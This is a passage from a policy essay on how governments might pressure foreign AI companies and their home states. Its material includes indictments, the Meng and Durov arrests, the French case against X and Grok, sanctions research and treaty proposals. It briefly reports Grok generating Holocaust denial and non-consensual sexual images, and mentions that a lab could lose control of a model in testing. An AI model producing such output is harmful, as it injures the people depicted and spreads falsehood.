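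Supporters of the charges could point to the US-China cyber agreement of 2015, in which President Xi promised that China would not support commercial hacking. Many observers thought the 2014 indictment had helped bring it about, and Chinese hacking seemed to decline afterwards. Goldsmith and Williams give two other explanations, that Chinese hackers became better at hiding and that Xi was cracking down on officials who hacked for their own profit. Several of the thefts charged in later indictments also took place after Xi's promise.

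They even suspect the charges did harm. If a government announces that thieves have taken billions of dollars' worth of secrets, then punishes almost nobody, other countries may conclude that it can't defend itself. They admit, though, that the charges might have worked alongside trade measures or secret cyber operations, which the public record can't show.

Hinck and Maurer, whose article was partly a reply, counted 24 cases against 93 foreign nationals since 2013, covering hackers and online propagandists linked to several governments. They agree the charges had not made governments stop, but they think deterring governments is the wrong test. An indictment sets out evidence in unusual detail, which helps to convince allies and sceptical engineers that the accusation is true. It can also frighten off private hackers who work for a foreign government on the side. Canada arrested one such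 hacker, Karim Baratov, over a hack of the internet company Yahoo, and others may have decided that the work wasn't worth the risk. Hinck and Maurer concede that nobody has followed up on many of the people charged, so the effect is hard to judge.

The dispute continued in 2020, when the United States charged four Chinese military officers with stealing data from the credit-reporting company Equifax. Williams repeated the argument that indictments fail in Brookings' *The Dubious Strategy of Indicting the Chinese Equifax Hackers*. Just Security's *Disrupt, Don't Indict* proposed that the United States disrupt state hackers' operations instead of indicting them.

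Goldsmith and Williams are more convincing about governments. If a home government considers an AI project vital, charging one of the project's executives will hardly change its mind. But Hinck and Maurer's point about private hackers is more relevant to AI than their critics' examples, because AI developers employ civilians. Unlike an army officer in Shanghai, who probably never would have taken a job in California, an AI researcher might well want one. A credible threat of charges could therefore make it harder for a company to recruit people for smuggling or theft, though it wouldn't stop lawful research.

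One case from the campaign also lets us compare charges with export controls. In the autumn of 2018, the Justice Department charged Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned chipmaker, with stealing designs from the American company Micron. In the same week, the Commerce Department banned exports of American components to Jinhua over the alleged theft. The ban led American equipment suppliers to pull out, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled within months. In 2024, more than five years after the ban, a federal judge acquitted the company because prosecutors hadn't proved the theft.

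### Meng Wanzhou and the two Canadians

On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, Ren Zhengfei, while she was changing planes at Vancouver airport. The United States had asked Canada to extradite her for misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. At a meeting in 2013 she had described Skycom, a company doing business in Iran, as a partner of Huawei, when Huawei controlled it. Prosecutors said that HSBC had therefore risked breaking American sanctions without knowing it.

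Nine days later China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for a conflict-research group, and Michael Spavor, a Canadian businessman who organised trips to North Korea. Beijing accused them of endangering national security and denied any connection with Meng, a denial few people outside China believed. In 2019 China also blocked much of its canola imports from Canada. Meng spent most of the next three years on bail in her house in Vancouver, wearing an electronic ankle tag, while Kovrig and Spavor were in Chinese jails.

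The arrest soon became part of American trade policy. Within two weeks Trump told Reuters he would intervene in the case if that would help him get a trade deal with China. His remark gave Meng's lawyers grounds to argue that the prosecution was political, and gave Beijing reason to think the United States might release her in exchange for concessions.

In September 2021 Meng and the prosecutors signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a case and later drop it if the defendant keeps to certain terms. Meng admitted in writing that she had misled HSBC, but she pleaded not guilty and paid no fine. She flew home the same day, and China released Kovrig and Spavor after more than 1,000 days in detention. The White House denied that this was a trade, but it was widely seen as one. Sisak and Neumeister (2026) call it a prisoner swap in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is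 guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*.

Prosecutors obtained a signed admission about their main allegation concerning Iran. The agreement did not require Huawei to change how it did business, and in 2022 the company made Meng one of its rotating chairs.

Canada suffered most from the arrest, although it was only honouring an extradition treaty and had no dispute of its own with Meng. Hinck and Maurer warned in 2019 that allies might have to choose between helping American police and keeping good relations with China. An outside government that wants the head of an AI company arrested in transit has to find another country willing to take that risk after what happened to Canada.

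### Huawei on trial

Prosecutors continued the case against Huawei itself. They had announced the charges in January 2019, and a year later they added racketeering and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. A racketeering charge lets prosecutors present separate acts as one organisation's pattern of conduct, so they could put episodes from two decades and several countries before one jury. They allege that a Huawei worker took a robotic arm from a competitor's laboratory so that colleagues could photograph and measure it, and that someone working for Huawei slipped into a competitor's booth at a Chicago trade show to photograph the circuits inside a device.

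The trial in Brooklyn lasted from September to November 2026. On 24 November the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. It also convicted three subsidiaries, two of them American, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). But it acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, and of conspiracy to obstruct justice. No individual stood trial. The judge is due to sentence the company in September 2027 and could impose penalties of billions of dollars. Huawei says it will appeal.

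It's hard to name anything Huawei does differently because of eight years of prosecution. Much of the conduct the jury heard about was already old when the case began, so Huawei may have stopped some of it for other reasons. Its lawyers said the company had recalled routers containing code copied from Cisco more than two decades ago, and that this led to its present "compliance culture". Whether or not that's true, nobody has shown that the prosecution created such a culture. Huawei still says all the charges were without merit.

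ZTE had kept its supply of American parts by pleading guilty, but nobody was offering to restore Huawei's lost suppliers in exchange for a guilty plea. Huawei could either accept a conviction and a large fine or pay lawyers to fight the charges for years, which it could easily afford.

The sentence might have more effect than the trial did. American courts can put a convicted company on probation and order it to set up a compliance programme. A judge in Brooklyn could probably enforce this at the American subsidiaries, but would have much less power over the headquarters in Shenzhen, where the important decisions are made. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Ganglani that the verdict would only strengthen Beijing's resolve to support the company.

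The verdict may also become part of a trade deal, as ZTE's ban did. The trial continued when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen while the jury was hearing evidence. But sentencing is almost a year away, and an American president can pardon a company. In March 2025, Trump pardoned the company that owns BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

### Pavel Durov changes Telegram's rules

French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder and chief executive of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed at an airport near Paris on 24 August 2024. Investigators had complained for years that Telegram ignored requests for information about drug dealers, fraudsters and people who shared images of child abuse.

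Four days later judges placed Durov under formal investigation. In France this means judges see serious or consistent evidence of an offence, but they may still drop the case. The suspected offences included complicity in running a platform for illegal transactions and refusing to hand over data the authorities had lawfully requested. The judges released him on bail of €5 million, but he had to report to the police twice a week and couldn't leave France.

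Telegram changed quickly. In early September it removed a feature for finding strangers nearby, which Durov said scammers had been abusing. Later that month it announced that it would give the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Its published policy had previously covered only terrorism suspects. In December it joined a British scheme for detecting images of child abuse, after refusing for years.

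Telegram appears to have applied the new policy, judging by its own transparency figures. From January to September 2024 it answered 14 requests from the United States, concerning 108 users. By the end of the year it had answered 900, concerning 2,253 users. Police forces probably sent more requests once they heard that Telegram was answering, which they would have had little reason to do under the old policy.

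Durov's arrest is the most likely cause of the changes, which came within a month of it and after years of complaints. European regulators were also putting pressure on the company at the time, however. Durov said Telegram had been able to disclose criminals' details since 2018 and had only made its rules the same everywhere.

Several features of the case helped France. Durov, who had to report to a French police station, controlled Telegram almost completely and could change its rules himself. France's demand was narrow and easy to meet. Answering police requests hurt Telegram's reputation for privacy somewhat, but the company could keep its users and revenue. France also faced little retaliation. Durov holds French, Russian and Emirati citizenship, and Telegram has its headquarters in Dubai. The United Arab Emirates asked for consular access to him but took no French hostages and announced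 no sanctions.

French judges let Durov visit Dubai in March 2025 and lifted his travel ban that November, but the investigation continued. In April 2026 he accused France of using criminal investigations to suppress free speech and privacy, according to Brussels Signal (2026). Although the arrest didn't win him over, Telegram has kept its new disclosure policy since the travel ban ended, perhaps because police forces in many countries now expect it to answer their requests.

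### France investigates X, Grok and Elon Musk

Durov was defending Elon Musk when he made that accusation. French prosecutors have been investigating Musk's social media platform X since 2025, at first over suspicions that it had manipulated its algorithms and extracted data fraudulently. They widened the case to include Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company xAI, after it generated text denying aspects of the Holocaust and sexual images of real people without their consent. This case, unlike the others, directly concerns the head of a company that builds frontier AI models.

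Tech Policy Press' *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation Into Elon Musk's X* collects statements listing the suspected offences. The offences concern what Grok and X have shown the public and how X has handled data. None concerns the power of xAI's models or how the company trains them. French law prohibits denying crimes against humanity and spreading sexual deepfakes, so Grok's output could give prosecutors a case, but they would have no such case against a dangerous model that produced nothing illegal.

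In February 2026 police searched X's Paris office, and prosecutors asked Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to come to interviews on 20 April (JURIST, *France prosecutors search platform X offices for alleged cybercrimes*, 2026). Prosecutors said they wanted to use the voluntary interviews to hear how the executives planned to comply with French law. According to Fortune (2026), they also suspected that someone had stirred up the controversy over Grok's images to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June.

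The US government sided with Musk. Three days before the interviews, the Justice Department wrote to France refusing to help, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. It accused France of using criminal law "to regulate a public square" in a way contrary to the US constitution. According to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026), Paris prosecutors answered that they knew of no such letter and stressed their independence. Musk, who had earlier called the case politically motivated, didn't attend the interviews.

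On 6 May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers. They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, according to the announcement their office published the next day (Parquet de Paris, 2026). If anyone summoned doesn't respond, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk's absence therefore doesn't stop the case, as the prosecutors also said in Bernama's *France Opens Judicial Probe Into Musk and X After Interview No-Show* (2026).

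According to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026), Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutors' office, was still calling in late August for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. She did so in a book that was about to appear. The judges had apparently not yet acted on the request. A prosecutor who publishes a book about her contest with a suspect makes it easier for the suspect's government to call the case political.

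In January 2026, before the search of its office, X restricted Grok's ability to undress people in photographs. French prosecutors had by then added the images to their investigation, but Indonesia and Malaysia had also blocked Grok altogether, and Britain's media regulator had opened its own investigation. The French case was therefore at most part of the reason for the change.

A warrant would restrict Musk's travel beyond France, because French judges can issue one that is valid throughout the European Union, including Germany, where Tesla, his car company, has a factory near Berlin. But Lawfare doubts that there was ever a real chance of Musk being arrested as Durov was, because he isn't French and has the American government's support. Washington had already retaliated over European rules for American platforms in December 2025, when it imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU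 commissioner, and four other Europeans whom it accused of promoting censorship.

### Which leaders an arrest can influence

The main cases differ in whether police could arrest anyone and in how the home government reacted.

| Target | Time in custody or on bail | Home government's reaction | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese military hackers, charged in 2014 | None | China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues | Detected theft fell for a time, for disputed reasons |
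| Meng and Huawei | Almost three years in Canada | China detained two Canadians | None visible |
| Durov and Telegram | Four days in custody, then bail in France | The Emirates asked for consular access | Telegram gave police much more data |
| Musk, X and xAI | None so far | The United States refused legal help | X restricted Grok under pressure from several countries |

Arrests seem to work on leaders who travel and whose home governments won't retaliate. Four cases can't prove that, and Durov's case differs from Meng's in other ways. Meng didn't run Huawei, and nothing she could have offered would have resolved the American fear that the company might spy for China. If Canada had arrested her father, China might have retaliated even harder.

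Even a convicted person may not serve the full sentence. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in 2018 and extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aviation secrets. He went home after six years, when the two countries exchanged prisoners. A government that wants its people back can detain foreigners to trade for them, and China has far more foreign executives within reach than most countries do.

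Few leaders of frontier AI companies meet both conditions. American leaders travel widely, but their government is willing to protect them, or at least those it favours. Chinese leaders are travelling less, partly because of Meng's arrest. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid the United States, partly because they feared the US government might detain one as a bargaining chip. Arresting one executive can thus put many others out of reach. That leaves companies in places such as Britain, Canada or the Emirates, whose governments might agree to restrain a project if an outside government simply asked.

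Even with a founder in custody, prosecutors couldn't easily drop the charges in exchange for a halt to an AI project. The case against Durov worked partly because France was investigating the same conduct it wanted to change. If prosecutors charged a founder with bank fraud and then offered to drop the case if the founder stopped a training run, the founder's lawyers would call the fraud charge a pretext. Judges in the country holding the founder might agree and refuse extradition. Trump gave Meng's lawyers an argument of this kind merely by mentioning trade in a remark about her.

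## Demanding that the home government act

If an outside government gets the home government to use its police and inspectors against an AI project, the outside government doesn't have to trace a founder's bank accounts or wait for the founder to pass through a country that would arrest them. But it then depends on officials who answer to the home government and may want the project to succeed.

### Where a demand can fail

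Suppose an outside government tells a home government to halt a training run or face heavy tariffs. For the threat to work, the home government has to believe it and value the project less than what the tariffs would take away. It also has to be able to stop the company, and the outside government has to be able to see that it has. If each of these four conditions had an independent 70 per cent chance of being met, all four would be met only about 24 per cent of the time.

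A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would also hurt the government making it. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent. China responded with high tariffs of its own and limits on exports of rare-earth metals, which American manufacturers needed. In May the two governments agreed to a truce that lowered the American rate to 30 per cent. If Washington threatened tariffs over an AI project, officials in Beijing would presumably remember this, along with ZTE's settlement, in which a request from Xi helped to end a seven-year ban after three months. A home government also has little reason to make a first concession if it expects a new demand after each one.

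A threat can fail even when everyone believes it. A 1994 American law required sanctions on almost any country that tested a nuclear weapon, which left little room for bluffing. India tested anyway in May 1998. Pakistan saw the United States impose the sanctions on India and still tested its own weapons about two weeks later. Both governments wanted the bomb more than they feared losing American aid and loans, and by the end of 2001 the United States had lifted most of the sanctions. A government that expects frontier AI to decide its military future may make the same choice.

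Some governments might agree to a demand but be unable to carry it out. A company can move its staff and servers abroad before an order arrives. If it has already published an open-weight model, no order can recall the copies people have downloaded.

Finally, a government can comply and get no credit for it. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed its biological weapons and the chemical weapons it had not declared to the UN, without inspectors present or proper records. It could never prove what it had done, and the sanctions stayed in place until the American-led invasion of 2003. A home government that quietly ended a training run could face the same problem, because an idle data centre looks much like a busy one from outside, apart from its power use, and the chips could be running a different model a week later.

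### How often sanctions change a state's policy

The best-known count of economic sanctions against states is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, whose third edition appeared in 2007. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target met the demand and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a partial concession could count if the sanctions had contributed substantially to it. They divided some of their 174 case studies into several parts, which gave 204 attempts in total.

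| Aim of the sanctions | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Change of regime | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Disrupting a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 70 | 34% |

For a government, stopping its companies from smuggling chips would probably count as a modest change, but giving up frontier AI would be a major one.

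The political scientist Robert Pape thought even these rates were far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Pape reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the previous edition and accepted only five, a success rate of about 4 per cent. Pape argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, that the target had never conceded in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were too unclear to judge.

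Elliott replied that governments rarely use sanctions on their own, and that a measure can contribute to a result without being sufficient for it. This is a reasonable defence of the 34 per cent figure as a measure of what sanctions add to a wider campaign. But nobody is likely to back a demand on the United States or China with an invasion, so cases in which force also played a part are weak evidence about demands over AI. Pape's figure may be the better guide for a demand that either country give up a frontier project.

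Both counts consist mostly of sanctions that governments imposed, which may make sanctions look less effective than they are. A target that expects to give in can do so when it is threatened and avoid the penalty, so the targets that end up sanctioned are the more stubborn ones. Daniel Drezner tested this idea on American cases in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). He found that a significant share of the disputes ended before Washington imposed anything, and that those disputes produced larger concessions than the ones that went further. Biersteker and van Bergeijk reached a similar view of threats.

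Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) applies the argument to nuclear weapons. Miller finds that since the late 1970s American sanctions have failed to stop weapons programmes already under way, but that the threat of sanctions has discouraged countries that depend on the United States from starting one. South Korea is an earlier example of such dependence. In the mid-1970s it agreed to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, but dropped the purchase after Washington warned that the deal could damage their whole relationship, including the alliance that protected South Korea from the North.

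If AI is similar, American threats could keep a dependent ally from starting a frontier project. They would be much less useful against China, which started years ago and doesn't rely on American protection.

### The threat before Xi's state visit

The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking is the clearest case of Beijing changing its stated policy after Washington threatened Chinese companies. That April, President Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of people and companies that took part in serious hacking or profited from it. At the end of August, American newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use the order. *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft* (Paletta and Davis, 2015) reported that officials expected to name about five Chinese companies. Xi was due in Washington a few weeks later for his first state visit.

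Goldsmith (2015), in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*, was skeptical of the reports. Goldsmith listed years of similar leaks that had come to little and predicted symbolic sanctions at most. Goldsmith also thought American companies had more to lose than gain from escalation, and that indecision in public was destroying whatever deterrence remained.

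Beijing seems to have judged the risk differently. Segal and Laskai report in *A New Old Threat* that it sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's top officials, to negotiate because sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's visit. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. The United States did not impose the sanctions it had prepared.

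The threatened penalties would have fallen on companies, but Xi also stood to lose a successful visit, and its fixed date gave the threat a deadline. Goldsmith's objection about vague, repeated threats was sound in general but applied less that month.

The main evidence on whether the hacking stopped is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. The company reviewed its records on 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on American networks. According to Segal and Laskai's summary of its monthly counts, active break-ins fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

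Most of that drop came before the agreement. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year earlier. According to NDTV, FireEye's report said the fall was steepest in the summer before the visit. The company suspects that the hackers may have held back that summer to avoid bad publicity. After the agreement, 13 groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. FireEye could see only part of the activity, mostly on its own customers' networks.

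The decline has several other explanations besides the better hiding and the crackdown on corrupt officials that Goldsmith and Williams mention. Xi was also reorganising the army and putting its hackers under central control. According to New York Times reporting quoted by China Digital Times (2016), American intelligence officials believed that much of the hacking had moved from the army to China's intelligence agencies, which could call it national security work. Some of it may also have shifted to targets in other countries. Segal points out in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* that the security company Kaspersky saw Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly triple in the first seven months of 2016.

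Goldsmith (2016) suggests in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* that American accusations may have helped Xi. Leaders in Beijing may not have known everything their officers were doing until they saw the indictments and published reports. If so, Washington mainly gave information to a leader who already wanted to discipline his hackers, and the threat of sanctions had less effect than it seemed.

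By 2018 the lull was over, and several security companies were reporting new Chinese attacks on American firms. In November Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency accused China of violating the agreement but said the number of attacks had dropped dramatically, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* Segal and Laskai give two possible reasons for the relapse. Beijing may never have meant to stop and may have used the pause to hand the work to more skilful spies. Or it may have stopped keeping its promise because the Trump administration had imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment anyway, so China no longer gained anything by complying.

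Meng's hurried trip is difficult to explain without the threat of sanctions, so the threat probably produced the agreement. Whether it also produced the fall in hacking is much less clear. Washington also won some lasting recognition for the rule. China made a similar promise to Britain a month later, and in November 2015 the Group of Twenty, which includes China, accepted the same principle. But the agreement contained no inspections, and because it banned theft for "commercial advantage", the two sides could dispute whether it covered stolen designs that also had a military use. A promise not to train "dangerous" AI models would be open to the same kind of dispute.

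### NSO Group and Israel's export list

Israel had much less reason to resist, because the United States made no public demand on it. In early November 2021 the Commerce Department put two Israeli spyware makers, NSO Group and Candiru, on the Entity List because foreign governments had used their products against officials, journalists and others. NSO makes Pegasus, which can take over a phone without its owner noticing. The State Department said it wasn't taking action against the governments of the countries where the companies were located.

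Later that month the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the defence ministry had cut the number of countries to which Israeli firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. The new list consisted mainly of Western democracies and no longer included Mexico, Morocco, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, all of which had reportedly bought offensive tools from NSO (Orbach, 2021, *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE*).

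The dates don't establish that the American listing prompted the ministry's new list, though people often describe it that way. The ministry issued the list in early November, at almost the same time as the listing. It could have been reacting only if it knew in advance what Commerce was planning, and Orbach says it's unclear whether it did. Israeli officials had also met secretly with French officials about NSO's spyware about a week before the change, according to The Record. Calcalist named no sources, and the ministry did not confirm that it had revoked any licences, as The Hindu's *Israel slashes list of countries that can buy cyber tech* noted.

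The American measures are a more likely cause of Israel's next step. On 6 December, three days after a White House spokeswoman called NSO's software a security risk to American personnel, the ministry announced stricter terms for buyers. They had to promise to use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime, and Israel could revoke the licence or shut down the system if they broke the promise, according to DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* (2021). Under the new form, expressing an opinion or criticism did not in itself count as terrorism, Janes reported.

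Three of the four conditions for a successful demand were in place. Offensive tools brought in perhaps a tenth of the Israeli cyber industry's $10 billion in yearly revenue, by Orbach's figures, far less than Israel gets from its alliance with the United States. Israel could believe that Washington would act, because it just had. The ministry already licensed these exports, so it could change what companies sold by editing a list. The fourth condition, visibility, was missing. The ministry told Calcalist that it doesn't disclose how it supervises defence exports, so outsiders could learn only from leaks whether anything had changed.

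Israel also could not control everyone with the relevant skills. Tal Dilian, the former Israeli intelligence officer behind Intellexa, worked through companies in Greece and elsewhere, outside the Israeli licensing system. A government that restrains its AI companies could lose some of their engineers to a country with looser rules, although engineers who left to develop frontier models would also need a new data centre.

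### What Beijing can do when it wants to

When American officials ask Beijing to restrain a Chinese company, the government may reply that it doesn't control private business, but two decisions in 2026 make that hard to accept.

Manus, which makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users, started in China. After American investors led by Benchmark put $75 million into it in May 2025, it closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it that December, and Beijing blocked the deal the following April. China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued the order to undo the purchase, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

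Meta complied even though it was American, Manus was formally Singaporean and the sale had already gone through. In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to phase the product out, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). In August, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data it had gathered since the sale (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls this a rare unwinding of a big cross-border technology deal.

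It isn't clear why Meta gave way. It earns a great deal from Chinese companies that advertise on its platforms abroad, and the founders of Manus presumably still had relatives and interests in China. Either would have given Beijing influence far outside China. If Beijing can undo a finished sale between two foreign companies, it can surely order a laboratory in Hangzhou to stop a training run. Checking that the laboratory had obeyed might be harder, because training runs, unlike sales, aren't public.

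The second decision followed an American complaint. In a 154-page report published on 10 September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of secretly passing their customers' questions to its Claude models and harvesting the answers. Anthropic counted roughly 190 million exchanges. More than 151 million came from Alibaba, about 23 million from Moonshot and some 12 million from DeepSeek, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026).

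Within two weeks China's internet regulator had summoned all seven companies and opened an inquiry into two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot, as The Information first reported in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The regulator was responding to a worry about leaked data rather than to American pressure, though Washington had been threatening Moonshot with sanctions since July. Some of the customers' questions contained sensitive material, and Beijing feared that Chinese military, police and company data had reached an American firm, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. If the regulator had wanted to stop the copying, it would have started with Alibaba, which had done most of it, but Alibaba was not the focus of the inquiry. By late September the regulator had not decided on any penalty. The day before Anthropic's report came out, a Foreign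 Ministry spokeswoman had rejected a similar American accusation as groundless.

Both decisions served Beijing's own aims of keeping AI talent and technology out of American hands and keeping Chinese data in China. Neither is evidence that Beijing would restrain a company for another country's benefit.

Still, the inquiry could give Washington some of what it wanted. If the regulator forbids Chinese developers to send customers' questions to Claude, one method of copying will become riskier for them, whatever the reason for the ban. Anthropic prompted the inquiry by publishing facts that Beijing cared about, much as Goldsmith thinks American indictments helped Xi to discipline his hackers. An outside government could likewise reveal that a laboratory has lost control of a model in testing, or that foreign spies have stolen it. The home government may not know this, and would want to stop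 such a project for its own sake. This approach costs far less than a trade war, but it works only where the two governments' interests overlap and the home government believes what its rival tells it.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In their separate texts, the White House wrote of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China called it AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

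In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how it would work. The agreement could mean that an officer must approve each strike, or only that someone must be able to switch the system off.

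American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US presidency changed hands, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An unwritten understanding between two leaders is at least as fragile, since their successors may disagree about its terms.

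None of these commitments obliges either government to limit AI training or restrain a private company. The incident channel might still help an outside government make a demand. Officials can use it to say privately that a particular laboratory worries them, and the other government could act on the warning without seeming to obey an ultimatum.

### Putting the duty on states

Several proposals would go much further and make governments answerable for any dangerous AI project on their territory. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology founder Alexandr Wang assume that no major power will let a rival achieve AI dominance. They expect states to sabotage any project that seems about to achieve it, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if nothing else works.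 They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

The threat of sabotage targets states even where a private company runs the project. A government that expects rivals to attack a data centre on its soil has a strong reason to find out what the company is doing there. Sabotage is also harder to offset than economic penalties, because a government can compensate a company for lost sales but can't easily replace a wrecked data centre. But it shares the other weaknesses of those penalties. An attack on a nuclear power's territory could start a war, so the target may not believe the threat. The attackers would also have to recognise a bid for dominance in time, which may be hard because AI companies release stronger models every few months and no single release need look decisive.

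Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to keep advanced chips and powerful models away from terrorists, as they already do with nuclear material. This part of their proposal requires less of the major powers, because none of them wants terrorists to have such models.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, well below what companies have used for their frontier models. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Each member state would have to enforce these limits on its own companies, and members could act against any state that went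 ahead regardless, using sabotage or force as a last resort. The institute acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Treaties of this kind can restrict private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires its members to ban chemical weapons work by anyone on their territory, and international inspectors have made thousands of visits to ordinary chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines.

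If a treaty required the home government to act, an outside government would not have to argue that it should, and inspectors could report whether it had complied. The outside government would still need a way to respond if the home government refused. North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. It kept its nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed in response.

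## What counterterrorism practice shows

For decades, governments have fought terrorist groups abroad both by targeting them directly and by pressing their host governments. Like an AI company, a terrorist group is a private organisation, and it often operates beyond the reach of the outside government's police. Its host government may support it, tolerate it or be too weak to stop it. The comparison is limited because AI companies are lawful businesses, and nothing in the counterterrorism record would justify violence against the people who work for them. But that record contains a lot of evidence on how organisations cope with losing money or leaders, and on why some host governments give in to pressure while others refuse.

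### Listing terrorist groups

The US State Department has kept a list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations since 1997. A group is eligible if it is foreign, engages in terrorism or has the capability and intent to do so, and threatens American citizens or national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List*. Banks must freeze a listed group's money, its members can't enter the United States, and Americans who give it material support can go to prison.

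The amounts frozen have been small. By the end of 2014 the Treasury had blocked almost $22 million belonging to sanctioned terrorists, according to Phillips (2018), in *Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation, International Cooperation, and Terrorism*. Fear of prosecution may matter more. Between 1997 and 2004 the banana company Chiquita paid at least $1.7 million in extortion money to a Colombian paramilitary group. The United States listed the group in 2001 and later fined Chiquita $25 million. A New York man went to prison for more than five years for selling access to Hezbollah's television channel. Listed groups have turned to cash couriers, kidnapping and the drug trade, which bring in money but carry their own risks.

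The UN's list began as pressure on a host government. In October 1999 the Security Council demanded that the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over Osama bin Laden. The United States had indicted him over the bombing of two of its embassies in East Africa. If the Taliban refused, all states had to freeze Taliban funds and ground Taliban aircraft from 14 November, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands That Taliban Turn Over Usama bin Laden* (1999). The Council could bind every UN member because it had found that the Taliban's failure to meet an earlier demand was a threat to international peace. The Taliban still refused, and in December 2000 the Council extended the freeze to bin Laden and his associates. A committee later added Yassin Kadi to this list.

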